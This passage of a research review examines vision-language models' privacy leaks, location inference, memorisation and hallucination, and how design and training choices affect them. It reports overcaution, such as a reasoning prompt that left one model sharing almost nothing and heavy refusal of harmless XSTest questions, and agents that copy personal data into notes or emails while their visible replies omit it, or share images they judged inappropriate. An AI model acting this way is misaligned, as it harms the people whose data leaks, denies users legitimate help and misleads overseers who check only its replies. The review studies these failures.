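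The models copied the personal data into the note or email in 309 of 392 usable trials (78.8%). In nearly all of these, the visible reply did not contain the data, so someone checking only the replies would have missed the leak. In one example, the model reported only that it had saved the onboarding details, but the note included a credit card number.

Disclosure recurred across models and kinds of image. It occurred in 64% to 88% of trials for each of five layouts, from chat windows to forms. The tool had a larger effect:

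| What the model could do with the details | Trials in which it passed on the personal data |
|---|---|
| Save a note | 86.3% |
| Send an email | 71.3% |
| Search the web | 1.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that search queries are short and a phone number is seldom useful in them, while writing a note or an email encourages the model to keep whatever it sees. If so, the models left the data out of searches because it wasn't useful, not because it was private. The models also differed in ways that the average for emails doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the data into 40% of emails but 95.7% of notes, while GPT-5.4 copied it into about 90% of both.

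A system prompt telling the models not to transcribe personal data reduced disclosure from 78.8% to 2.0%. However, in 94.2% of trials the models did not use the tool at all, so they saved or sent nothing from the screenshot. They produced a note or an email without the personal data in only 3.8% of trials, compared with 17.3% before the instruction.

Whether a saved note is a leak depends on who can read it. Wang and colleagues label every personal detail as something the agent must not pass on, but a user who asks an assistant to save a contact's phone number wants the number in the note. The 78.8% is therefore better read as how often models copy personal data when nothing tells them to leave it out. It counts only exact copies, not paraphrases or partial numbers.

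### Repeating data from the conversation

Data may also come from text that the user supplied earlier. MultiTrust's test of this route asks a model for private information contained in the preceding conversation. Zhang and colleagues ran it with text alone, with an irrelevant image and with a relevant one, and give these refusal rates as an example:

| Requests refused | Text only | Irrelevant image | Relevant image |
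|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51% | 25.67% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 100% | 66.78% | 24% |

In all three conditions, the text contains both the private information and the request for it, so a model that followed a stable rule would refuse equally often. Instead, both models refused less often with any image than with none, and least often with a relevant one. Zhang and colleagues attribute MiniGPT-4's higher rates to its language backbone, which its developers kept frozen during multimodal training. These results come from only two old models, chosen to illustrate the effect, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give the wrong number.

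An agent can repeat far more personal data, because its tools can bring emails, messages and files into the conversation. Wang and Zhang (2026) apply contextual integrity to such agents in *MPCI-Bench*. From each of 1,026 VISPR photographs, they generated one story in which sharing the photograph is appropriate and one in which it isn't. In one example, a photographer's picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival could go to a cultural archivist, which is appropriate, or to an employer screening that person for a job, which isn't.

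The researchers turned each story into a record of an agent at work, cut off just before it sends anything. They asked 11 models whether sharing the photograph would be appropriate. Separately, they had the models complete the task and checked what they sent. The first column below is calculated from the published precision and recall:

| | Judged an inappropriate transfer to be appropriate | Shared the image when inappropriate | Shared the image when appropriate |
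|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% | 56.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 82.1% | 97.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 82.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 15% | 91.6% | 97.4% |

The models' judgements had little influence on their actions, and their failures were consistently towards completing the task. Mistral Large 3 judged only about one in 20 inappropriate transfers to be appropriate, but carried out more than four in five. GPT-4o shared the image only eight percentage points less often when it shouldn't than when it should. For GPT-5 the difference was 35 points, the largest of the 11 models, so it took some account of the setting.

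Models leaked sensitive text less often than images. GPT-4o disclosed it in 43.7% of inappropriate cases according to the paper's discussion, or 40.9% according to its results table, and GPT-5 did so in 20.2%. Wang and Zhang conclude that models protect text much better than images, but their stories don't isolate the effect of format. The task required the image, so an agent that left it out would fail. The sensitive text was something the sender happened to find alongside text that was fine to send, so an agent could omit it and still finish. A tester could measure the effect of format by putting the same fact in an image in one version of a story and in text in another.

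GPT-4o also helped to write the stories and graded the results. Human annotators checked 50 stories and mostly agreed on whether the sharing fitted its label, but agreed little on whether the stories were realistic. The exact rates may not hold in real work, though a flaw in the stories wouldn't easily explain why models acted against their own judgements of the same cases.

Wang and Zhang also tried prompts that might close the gap. Asking Mistral Large 3 to reason before acting cut inappropriate sharing of images from 82.1% to 8.6%, but appropriate sharing fell from 97.3% to 13.4%. It had become a model that shared almost nothing. The same approach barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B, which still shared 69.1% of the images it should have withheld. A prompt that asked specifically whether the transfer complied with privacy norms worked much better:

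| | Shared when inappropriate | Shared when appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, ordinary prompt | 82.1% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Large 3, question about norms | 29.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary prompt | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, question about norms | 13.1% | 90.4% |

Much of the leakage in these two models therefore happened because they didn't apply knowledge they had. Developers can also train models to refuse, which raises privacy scores but risks the same loss of usefulness as Mistral's reasoning prompt.

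### Inferring where a photograph was taken

A photograph with no address in it may still reveal where someone lives or has been. Privacy International's February 2026 report *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that widely available models can infer a photograph's location even after someone has removed its GPS data, and that most people don't know this. It lists stalking-related harms such as doxxing (publishing someone's private details), as well as covert surveillance and discriminatory policing.

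How well models can work out where a photo was taken depends heavily on the picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. Accuracy reached 61% on images resembling social media posts but was poor on generic street scenes. On 1,602 images from Google Street View, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) found a median error below 300 kilometres for many models, enough to identify a region but not a home. *AI Knows Where You Are*, a study using Korean street views, reports that the kind of input, such as an image alone or with a revealing caption, affected exposure more than the model's size or architecture did.

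These studies measure capability, but measuring leakage also requires knowing how much the model should have disclosed. For *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 real photographs, most of them showing people. Annotators chose the appropriate response to each: no location, only the country or city, or the exact place. They considered, among other things, whether the photographer had meant to show the location and whether anyone's face was visible. The annotators agreed well (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

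The researchers then asked each model where the photograph was taken, without any attempt to get round its safeguards:

| | Too specific | Not specific enough | As people expected | Within 1 km of the true place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 16.1% |
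| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% | 10.1% |

All five models gave the expected level of detail about half the time, but their errors ran in opposite directions, a difference that a benchmark reporting only accuracy would hide. GPT-5 was too specific nearly seven times as often as it was too vague, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually erred by withholding too much. On photographs for which people wanted no location given, GPT-5 gave one 83.5% of the time and Claude 20.4%.

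Errors were also predictable from the photograph. The five OpenAI models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely were only slightly more cautious when a face was visible or the photographer hadn't meant to share the location, while people changed their answers much more. So three of these models revealed too much far more often than too little when a face was visible, and all five tended to be too vague when none was. Any model that adjusts too little to the setting will show this pattern, whatever its average level of caution.

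More capable models still reveal too much. GPT-4.1 was too specific more often than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini (44.0% against 29.5%), probably because the smaller model was less sure of the location and so abstained more. As in MPCI-Bench, GPT-5 recognised the norms more often than it followed them. It chose the appropriate level of detail for 64.7% of photographs when given a set of options with guidance, compared with 45.3% when it simply answered the question.

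### When is a correct inference a leak?

Inferring a location from a photograph can be a leak, even though the photographer chose to publish every clue in it and a knowledgeable person could have drawn the same conclusion. People decide what to post partly by what they expect others to learn from it, and few expect a stranger to get a street address from the background. Once anyone can do this in seconds, a photograph reveals much more than it used to. Under contextual integrity, this is a new flow of information, even though the picture is the same.

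Not every such inference is a leak. Yang and colleagues contrast a tourist's photograph of a Las Vegas landmark, where the location is part of what the person wanted to show, with a photograph of a political protest, where the location could expose the participants. But their annotators had only the picture, so they couldn't know whether the person asking was a stranger or the photographer trying to place an old holiday photo. For protests and pictures of children, their instructions were to prefer no disclosure. The results therefore measure agreement with a reasonable set of default norms, not with the wishes of the people photographed.

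An incorrect disclosure can also do harm. Yang and colleagues' measure depends on how specific an answer is, not whether it is right, so some of the answers counted as GPT-5's errors probably named the wrong place. A wrong address doesn't expose the person in the picture, but it could lead a stalker to someone else's home.

Always refusing to give locations would remove these risks, but it would also withhold many acceptable answers. In another part of the experiment, GPT-5 was never less specific than people expected and was too specific for 61.1% of the photographs. This implies that the exact location was acceptable for about 39%. A model that never gave locations would withhold those answers, as well as the city or country where people would have accepted that much. It would withhold acceptable answers more often in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately selected sensitive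 photographs. Travellers, journalists checking where a news picture was taken, and people sorting family albums would lose a useful service.

Even Claude Sonnet 4 had much of this drawback without providing full protection, since it still gave a location for a fifth of the photographs that called for none. Models would make fewer errors of both kinds if they distinguished better between settings. Yang and colleagues reduced GPT-5's over-disclosure by 24.9% by showing it three similar photographs with the appropriate responses.

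### Reproducing training data

A model may also disclose personal data that appears in neither the picture nor the conversation. This is hard to test in commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues asked MultiTrust's models for the private contact details of 100 celebrities, using their photographs. GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Sonnet refused every request, while ShareGPT4V gave an address in nearly 30% of cases and a phone number or email address in no more than 8%. The researchers had no true details to compare these with, so the refusal rates don't show whether the details a model gave were memorized or hallucinated.

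Researchers can get round this by training a model on invented people. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) created 100 of them and trained Gemma 3 4B to name the person in a picture. In one experiment, each training picture also showed a three-digit number unrelated to the task, standing in for something like an identity number left visible in the background.

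They then found that the model had retained some information about the number, even though it never had to predict it. For each person, they compared the model's error on the naming task when the picture showed the true number with its error when the picture showed another person's. At the start of training, this comparison identified the true number at about the rate expected by chance. After 100 passes through the data, its AUROC was about 0.70, meaning that it ranked a true number above a false one roughly 70% of the time.

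When Wen and colleagues asked for the numbers directly, however, they got almost none. A model can therefore retain a statistical trace of personal data without being able to output the data. Someone who already suspects that a particular record was in the training data might still use that trace to check.

The danger is greater when the training task itself links a person to a fact. Wen and colleagues trained a model to give names for pictures and, separately, numbers for names. Given a new picture of one of these people, the model produced the right number 65% of the time, although no training example had connected a picture with a number. With written descriptions instead of pictures, the figure was only 11%. So a model might connect a face to a phone number by combining two records that reveal little separately, such as a captioned photograph and a list of names and phone numbers. The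 experiment used 100 people and repeated training on each, which makes the connection much easier to learn than it would be from a web-scale dataset.

For MM-Privacy's retention test, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 images with invented personal details. They then asked for a detail from the training images that wasn't in the current picture. When asked directly, Idefics2 produced email addresses in 33% of attempts, phone numbers in 27% and US social security numbers in 15%. LLaVA-1.5 produced none and refused almost every time.

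When Chen and colleagues trained Idefics2 on questions and answers instead of descriptions, the rate for social security numbers rose from 15% to 41%, while the rate for email addresses fell from 33% to 17%. How well a model protects one type of data is therefore not a safe guide to how well it will protect another. These figures are most relevant to companies that fine-tune a model on their own records. They don't measure how often a general model discloses data from its pretraining, where any one person's details are a tiny part of the training data.

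### Does duplication predict memorisation?

The clearest evidence comes from models that read only text. *PANORAMA* (2025) trained language models on synthetic posts, reviews and articles about 9,674 invented people. The models reproduced 8.8% of the personal details at least approximately when the training set held one copy of the data, and 51.2% when it held 25. In its review of earlier work, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) also links memorisation to duplication, as well as to model size and how much of the original context the prompt supplies.

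The number of times a personal detail appears in the data is a weaker predictor of how easily it can be recovered when there are few copies. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) examined a dataset in which each detail appeared fewer than ten times. More copies did not consistently make a detail easier to recover, and the type of data and its relation to the surrounding text also mattered. Earlier studies that found a strong linear relationship between copies and recovery included details with up to 100 copies and pooled all types of data.

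Both findings can be true. When the number of copies ranges from one to dozens, duplication has a large effect on average memorisation. When the range is narrow, other differences between records can hide that effect. Most private individuals' documents probably fall in a narrow range, because a photographed letter is likely to appear on a few web pages at most, while a celebrity's details may appear on thousands. The number of copies may therefore predict fairly well which kinds of data a model will memorise, but not whether it has memorised a particular person's address.

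The same relation is less certain for images. The trace that Wen and colleagues found grew with repeated training on the same pictures, which is consistent with that relation, but the training repeated the whole dataset rather than making some documents appear more often than others. Copies of an image on the web may also differ in size, cropping or caption. When Wen and colleagues replaced repeated pictures with varied pictures of the same person, the model became better at recognising that person in a new picture. Removing exact duplicates from a dataset might therefore leave much of the risk.

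An audit of image training data would need to take this into account. Girrbach and colleagues counted nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, but that count does not cover legible letters, bank cards or identity documents. Such pictures do exist on the public web, since VISPR's photographs of addresses and credit cards came from Flickr. To estimate the risk to the people concerned, an auditor would have to find these documents, group the different copies of each one, and check whether a model trained on the collection can reproduce what they contain.

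## Which differences between models come from training and design?

When users ask where a photograph was taken, GPT-5 usually errs by giving too much detail and Claude Sonnet 4 by giving too little. The two models come from different companies and probably differ in their training data, vision encoder, language backbone, safety training and surrounding filters. Any of these differences could have caused the gap in results.

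One can write the gap between the scores of models A and B as a sum:

score_A − score_B = encoder + backbone + data + tuning + filters + interactions + noise

Each term on the right is the part of the gap that comes from that difference. "Interactions" covers differences that matter only in combination, for example when a sharper encoder helps only if the backbone has learned to read small print. A leaderboard shows only the total gap. Adding more models is of limited help in separating the terms, because they tend to change together. A newer model usually has a better encoder, a better backbone and more safety training than an older one.

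| Evidence | What differs between the two results | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard gap | Almost everything | Which difference matters |
| Matched comparison | One component or training step, as nearly as possible | What else changed along with it |
| Controlled change | One thing, which the researcher altered | Whether other models, or another training run, would give the same result |

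### Changing the backbone, the encoder or the size

Augustin and colleagues made three matched comparisons using photographs from DASH, the web search for images that make a model report absent objects. They showed these photographs to models that the search had not targeted and counted how often those models also answered "yes". They also showed the models ordinary photographs that did contain the objects.

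| Component changed | Model | "Yes" to DASH images (object absent) | "Yes" when the object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 49% | 87% |
| Backbone | LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| Backbone | LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 26% | 81% |
| Encoder | Prismatic with CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Encoder | Prismatic with SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| Size | Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
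| Size | Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |

The backbone rows use only images found for PaliGemma with text queries. This makes the comparison fairer, because other images came from searches that targeted the Vicuna and Mistral versions directly, and those images were bound to fool them. The other rows average over all the image sets.

Augustin and colleagues conclude that the backbone and the encoder have a large effect on hallucination and that size has a small one. But in the last column, the Vicuna version also answers "yes" more often than the others when "yes" is right, as does the CLIP version compared with the SigLIP version. Part of each gap therefore comes from a general tendency to answer "yes", which a developer could change without improving the model's vision.

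Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate the two. It measures how well a model tells present objects from absent ones by

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the Llama version, d′ is 0.88 − (−0.64) = 1.52, and for the Vicuna version it is 1.13 − (−0.03), or about 1.15. If the Vicuna version had the Llama version's d′ but kept its own true-positive rate of 87%, it would wrongly answer "yes" to about 35% of the DASH images. So of the 23 points between the two, about 9 come from answering tendency and 14 from poorer discrimination. For the encoders, the 17-point gap splits about evenly.

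This split is only approximate, because it assumes normal curves and because the two sets of photographs aren't comparable. One set comes from standard collections, and the other from a search for images that fool models. Still, the backbone and the encoder both seem to affect discrimination, by roughly half as much as in the raw figures.

On the DASH-B benchmark, the Llama version correctly rejects 37.0% of absent objects and the Mistral version 30.1%, but the selection of images alone could explain this gap. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that fooled particular models, including the Mistral version but not the Llama version, and used images from that search in DASH-B. Answering tendency appears not to explain the gap, because both versions recognise 93.4% of the objects that are present.

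The SigLIP encoder is larger than the CLIP encoder and was trained on different data with a different objective, so the encoder comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. DASH also retrieves its images using CLIP's features, which may make them harder for a model with a CLIP encoder. The choice of target model explains little of the gap. LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP and PaliGemma uses SigLIP, but the CLIP version of Prismatic was easier to fool than the SigLIP version on both models' images, by 16 to 21 points on LLaVA-NeXT's and 15 to 16 points on PaliGemma's.

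Size is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the true-positive rates are equal. On all six sets of images, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was fooled between zero and three percentage points less often than the 7-billion-parameter version. DASH-B shows no steady gain from size either. InternVL2.5 correctly rejects 47% of absent objects at 8 billion parameters, 57% at 26 billion, 55% at 38 billion and 50% at 78 billion, while it recognizes 96% to 98% of present objects at every size.

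### A frozen backbone and a retrained one

A developer who adds vision to a language model can freeze the language model's weights or retrain them. MultiTrust includes one model of each kind built on Llama 2. A version of MiniGPT-4 kept the Llama 2 weights frozen, while the developers of mPLUG-Owl2 retrained them.

| | MiniGPT-4, frozen Llama 2 | mPLUG-Owl2, retrained Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to describe pornographic or violent images | 34.0% | 0% |
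| Refused harmful requests written inside an image | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Gave a harmful answer to those requests | 1.5% | 34.5% |
| Recognised risky objects | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Recognised risks in how objects are used | 42.9% | 81.0% |

mPLUG-Owl2 was better at recognising danger but much worse at refusing to take part in it. Zhang and colleagues infer that multimodal training can severely damage a backbone's existing safety training.

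The inference is plausible, but this pair is weak evidence for it because the models differ in many other ways. The original MiniGPT-4, built on Vicuna, joined an existing encoder to the language model with a single linear layer (*MiniGPT-4* (2023)). Training that layer took about ten hours on four GPUs, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained *mPLUG-Owl2* on about 348 million pairs of images and captions, then on a mixture of image questions and text-only instructions. They used a smaller encoder but trained it too, raised the image resolution from 224 to 448 pixels a side, and gave the language model separate parameters for processing images and text.

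The two models may not have started from the same version of Llama 2. Meta released a base version, which only continues text, and a Chat version with safety training. Ye and colleagues call their starting model LLaMA-2-7B and list LLaMA-2-Chat separately in a table of results, which suggests they started from the base version. If they did, there was little safety training for multimodal training to damage, and the comparison would show only that an aligned backbone refuses more than an unaligned one.

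Freezing a language backbone's weights doesn't preserve its behaviour. MiniGPT-4, whose backbone was frozen, refused far less often to repeat private details from a conversation when the request came with a relevant picture. The visual tokens in its input must have been enough to weaken its refusals. Retraining the backbone could weaken them further, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### The same model before and after

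*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison that ran the same tests on one aligned language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, before and after adding vision. The researchers trained the model on LLaVA's captions and instructions, after removing every example whose text or image was judged unsafe by separate classifiers.

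| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Harmful answers, both text benchmarks | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Refusals of harmless questions, XSTest | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The questions were text only, so no image could have interfered with the model's answers. Its general language ability stayed about the same, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the result. This is evidence that vision-language training can weaken safety behaviour even when the training data contain nothing obviously harmful, and it is much stronger evidence than the comparison between MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. However, the combined figure makes the rise look typical across benchmarks when it mostly reflects WildJailbreak, which the averages imply counts nearly eight times as much as SorryBench.

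Taken with the last row of the table, the results suggest that the training mainly made the model readier to answer any request, and only slightly reduced its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. That row covers XSTest, which contains questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original model refused two thirds of them. After the training, it refused far fewer requests of both kinds. If every answer that wasn't harmful is counted as a refusal, which is a simplification, the earlier formula gives a d′ of about 0.79 before the training and 0.75 after it.

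Lee and colleagues also report large changes in layers 6 to 14 of the network, which earlier research had linked to safety. This fits their view that the adaptation process itself erodes safety, but it doesn't show that images are the cause, because fine-tuning a language model on text often weakens its refusals too. To separate the effect of images from that of fine-tuning, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same questions and answers, with the pictures replaced by written descriptions.

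The model also gave harmful answers to 96.2% of harmful requests that came with images. This figure has no baseline, because Llama 2 Chat could not take images before the training. Harmful answers aren't the same as privacy leaks, although models of this period also relied largely on refusal to protect personal data.

### Training data and image resolution

Some of the LLaVA models in MultiTrust share an encoder and backbone but differ in training, so comparing them helps isolate its effect. Starting from the same components as LLaVA-1.5-13B, developers fine-tuned ShareGPT4V and LVIS-Instruct4V on instructions written with help from GPT-4, and gave LLaVA-RLHF extra training on human feedback about factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that both changes can help to some extent. Yet five of the six LLaVA models have overall scores within four points of one another, so the benefits were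 either small or confined to particular tasks.

The mixture of data had a clearer effect in an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same design on text instructions, image instructions or both. With image instructions alone, the model scored 45.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 51.8% with text instructions alone. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, it scored 25.7% compared with 43.6%. Training on both kinds gave scores of 51.6% and 43.2%, with hardly any loss on image questions, so learning to use images didn't have to weaken the model's language skills. These tests don't show whether mixing in ordinary text would also protect refusals.

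Ye and colleagues also varied the image resolution while keeping the rest of the model the same:

| Pixels per side | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | General questions (VQAv2) | Low-level perception (Q-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 42.5% | 76.8% | 62.2% |
| 336 | 49.8% | 78.5% | 62.4% |
| 448 | 54.3% | 79.4% | 62.6% |

Nearly all the benefit was in reading. At the lowest resolution, increasing the number of visual tokens per image from 8 to 64 also raised accuracy on TextVQA from 18.6% to 42.5%, but a further increase to 128 added only two points and slightly lowered the other scores.

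For the photograph of the desk, higher resolution should reduce errors in reading the letter but do less to prevent an invented mug, particularly if the mug comes from the model's prior. It should also make the woman's address easier to extract. But these experiments measured capability, so confirming either prediction would require measuring hallucination and leakage in one model at several resolutions. Several current models let users set the number of image tokens, so outsiders could do this without retraining.

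### Does the way a model writes its answer matter?

Most vision-language models generate text from left to right, while diffusion models fill in the blanks of an answer in an order based on their confidence. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compared six diffusion models with left-to-right models on hallucination and bias.

A preference for answering "no" seems to go with a model's generation of training, since recent models show it whether they use diffusion or write left to right. On POPE's random questions, where half the right answers are "yes", five of the six diffusion models answered "yes" 35% to 39% of the time. Among the newer left-to-right models, LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" 39% of the time, InternVL2.5 43% and Qwen2.5-VL 33%. One of the study's main findings is that diffusion models reverse the tendency of left-to-right models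 to answer "yes", but the left-to-right models that show this tendency strongly, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl, date from 2023. Both answered "yes" over 95% of the time.

Dimple, a diffusion model, and LLaVA-NeXT are a closer match because both were trained on the same data. Atabuzzaman and Thomas had them describe 500 photographs. Of the objects Dimple mentioned, 19.6% were absent from the photograph, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA-NeXT. At least one such object appeared in 34.5% of Dimple's descriptions and 30.1% of LLaVA-NeXT's. The published results on POPE's random questions are identical for the two models in every column, which may be a copying error. On the popular and adversarial questions, Dimple's accuracy was two points lower.

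Dimple and LLaVA-NeXT are not perfectly matched, since only Dimple has a Qwen-based backbone. The length limit also cut off 69% of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions and almost none of Dimple's. Invented objects tend to come late in a description, so the limit may have hidden some of LLaVA-NeXT's invented objects.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas therefore made a controlled change as well. They took the same trained weights and forced the model to fill in its blanks from left to right:

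| | Absent objects, as a share of those mentioned | Descriptions with an absent object | Descriptions with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple, usual order | 19.6% | 34.5% | 13.8% |
| Dimple, left to right | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, usual order | 18.4% | 30.9% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, left to right | 17.5% | 30.2% | 1.2% |

They conclude that the order determines fluency and leaves hallucination largely unchanged. That seems right for LaViDa-LLaDA. For Dimple, the change removed about two thirds of its gap with LLaVA-NeXT on both measures of hallucination, so the order may matter more than they suggest. But with only 500 photographs, a three-point difference in the share of descriptions with hallucinations could easily be chance. The fall in language errors is far too large to be chance.

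Halving the number of steps gave a similar result for LaViDa-LLaDA. The share of descriptions with language errors rose from 3.0% to 87.6%, while the share of absent objects barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.9%.

The backbone, by contrast, can change the direction of diffusion models' errors. LaViDa-LLaDA and LaViDa-Dream share an encoder and a training procedure but have different backbones. When asked to classify tightly cropped faces from FairFace by race, LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of the Latino faces and 84% of the Southeast Asian faces East Asian. LaViDa-LLaDA mostly labelled faces from these two groups Indian or White. FairFace's labels record how annotators perceived each face, and the boundaries between groups are blurry, but that would affect both models alike.

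Diffusion also doesn't determine whether a model makes more errors for men or women. Both LaViDa models were more accurate for women, by 13 and 10 points, while a third diffusion model, MMaDA-MixCoT, was more accurate for men by 23 points. MMaDA-MixCoT's gap almost vanished when the crop included more background.

The diffusion models' most striking weakness was a tendency to choose long answers in multiple-choice questions. When the correct name or description of a bird was short and the wrong options were long, LaViDa-Dream's accuracy fell to between 3% and 9%, depending on whether the options named the species. When the correct option was the long one, its accuracy was above 92%. Atabuzzaman and Thomas traced the tendency in LaViDa-LLaDA to the first step, because the option the model favoured there was its final answer at least 97% of the time. But Dream-VL, a diffusion model with the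 same Dream backbone as LaViDa-Dream, got 42% right where LaViDa-Dream got 9%, so the strength of the tendency must depend on something else in the design or training.

Other failures don't depend on whether a model writes by diffusion or from left to right. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Token Commits*, tested five diffusion models on 7,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, counts, attributes and relations. The models were reasonably good at judging whether an object was present (up to 90% accuracy) but much worse at counting and relations. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which writes from left to right, showed the same pattern.

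### Does reasoning training help?

Two of those five models, MMaDA-Base and MMaDA-MixCoT, are a rare matched pair for studying the effects of reasoning training. They share a backbone, but the developers also trained MixCoT on examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| | MMaDA-Base | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| Wrong "yes" answers, as a share of false statements | 42.5% | 14.5% |
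| Wrong "no" answers, as a share of true statements | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| "Yes" answers overall | 58.7% | 38.4% |

Reasoning training cut hallucinations by two thirds, counting only false positives. Much of that drop came from the model answering "no" more often, since it also missed more things that were there. But MixCoT did get better at telling true statements from false ones, as d′ rose from about 0.86 to 1.38.

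Atabuzzaman and Thomas had suggested the opposite, that MixCoT's training reinforces "yes" answers. MixCoT answered "yes" to 60% of POPE's adversarial questions, more than any other diffusion model, but they didn't test the base version. The comparison by Wang and colleagues makes their explanation unlikely, although the two studies asked different questions. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the extra training added new examples as well as a new style of answer.

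Preference training, another kind of late adjustment, can make hallucination slightly worse. On DASH-B, InternVL2.5-8B correctly said that an object was absent in 47.2% of cases without preference training and 42.3% with it. For the 26-billion-parameter version, the figures were 57.3% and 54.8%. Recognition of objects that were present barely changed.

Letting a finished model reason before it answers is different from training it to reason, and its effect is easier to test because the weights stay the same. In CounterCount, the counting test with altered images, reasoning before answering made only a small difference for four open models.

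### Why proprietary models often score better

In MultiTrust, GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Sonnet declined to describe an average of 69.5% of the pornographic and violent images, while most open models declined none. Publishing a model's weights can't by itself change what the model writes, so if proprietary models do better, the cause must be something that tends to accompany keeping the weights private, such as more safety training, a larger budget or a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model.

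Phi-3.5-Vision, whose weights Microsoft published, supports this view because it outscored three of the seven proprietary models on MultiTrust-X. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive safety training before release, which most other open models lacked. Phi also differs from those models in its data and backbone, so their explanation is only a reasonable guess. LLaVA-1.5-7B is better evidence that openness isn't the obstacle, because Zhang and colleagues raised its score from 48.5 to 69.7 by retraining it and replacing its encoder.

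The gap between open and proprietary models also depends on the test. On DASH-B, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified objects as absent more often than the best open model did, although the choice of images may have put open models at a disadvantage. On POPE, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy of 84.2% was lower than that of every open model in the same table, but it gave usable answers for only 77.5% of the images. On CounterCount's altered images, the open model Gemma-4-31B outscored Claude Sonnet 5.

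Outsiders can measure these gaps but can rarely explain them. MultiTrust's table of models leaves size, encoder and backbone blank for all four proprietary systems, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their analysis. A tester who uses such a model through a company's servers can't swap its encoder or examine it as it was before safety training, and may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

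Outside researchers can still make some controlled changes, such as rewording the system prompt, reducing the image's resolution or switching reasoning on and off. These tests can show what a finished model responds to, but not why GPT-5 reveals more locations than Claude Sonnet 4. That gap might come from differences in training data or safety training, or from a deliberate decision about how helpful to be. The developers could narrow down the cause by publishing results for the same model before and after each stage of its training.

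## Does retraining remove the failures, and at what cost?

Outsiders can at least retrain an open model and compare its failures before and after. The comparison tests possible causes as well as remedies. If changing one part of the training changes how often a failure occurs, that part affects the failure, though it may not have caused it originally. For example, training a model to answer "no" more often would make it report fewer coffee mugs that aren't in the image, regardless of why it reported them in the first place.

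### Five remedies on one model

Zhang and colleagues tried eight remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran each version through MultiTrust-X. Five of them cover the main approaches:

- RLAIF-V is preference training against hallucination, with feedback from an AI model in place of human ratings.
- Visual contrastive decoding also targets hallucination but leaves the weights alone. At each word, the software compares the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a corrupted copy, and favours words that depend on the real one. A mug that the model expects on any desk should lose out, because it scores nearly as well without a clear picture.
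- FARECLIP is a replacement vision encoder that resists images an attacker has altered.
- VLGuard is a set of about 2,000 risky requests, mostly paired with refusals.
- SPA-VL is a set of more than 90,000 examples for preference training, whose preferred answers are not always refusals.

Higher scores are better in every column:

| | Truthfulness: own errors | Truthfulness: misleading inputs | Bias and preference | Privacy leakage | Overall |
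|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 54.1 | 48.4 | 38.5 | 26.8 | 48.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4 | 38.4 | 51.8 | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 52.6 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| FARECLIP encoder | 45.6 | 35.3 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 50.2 |
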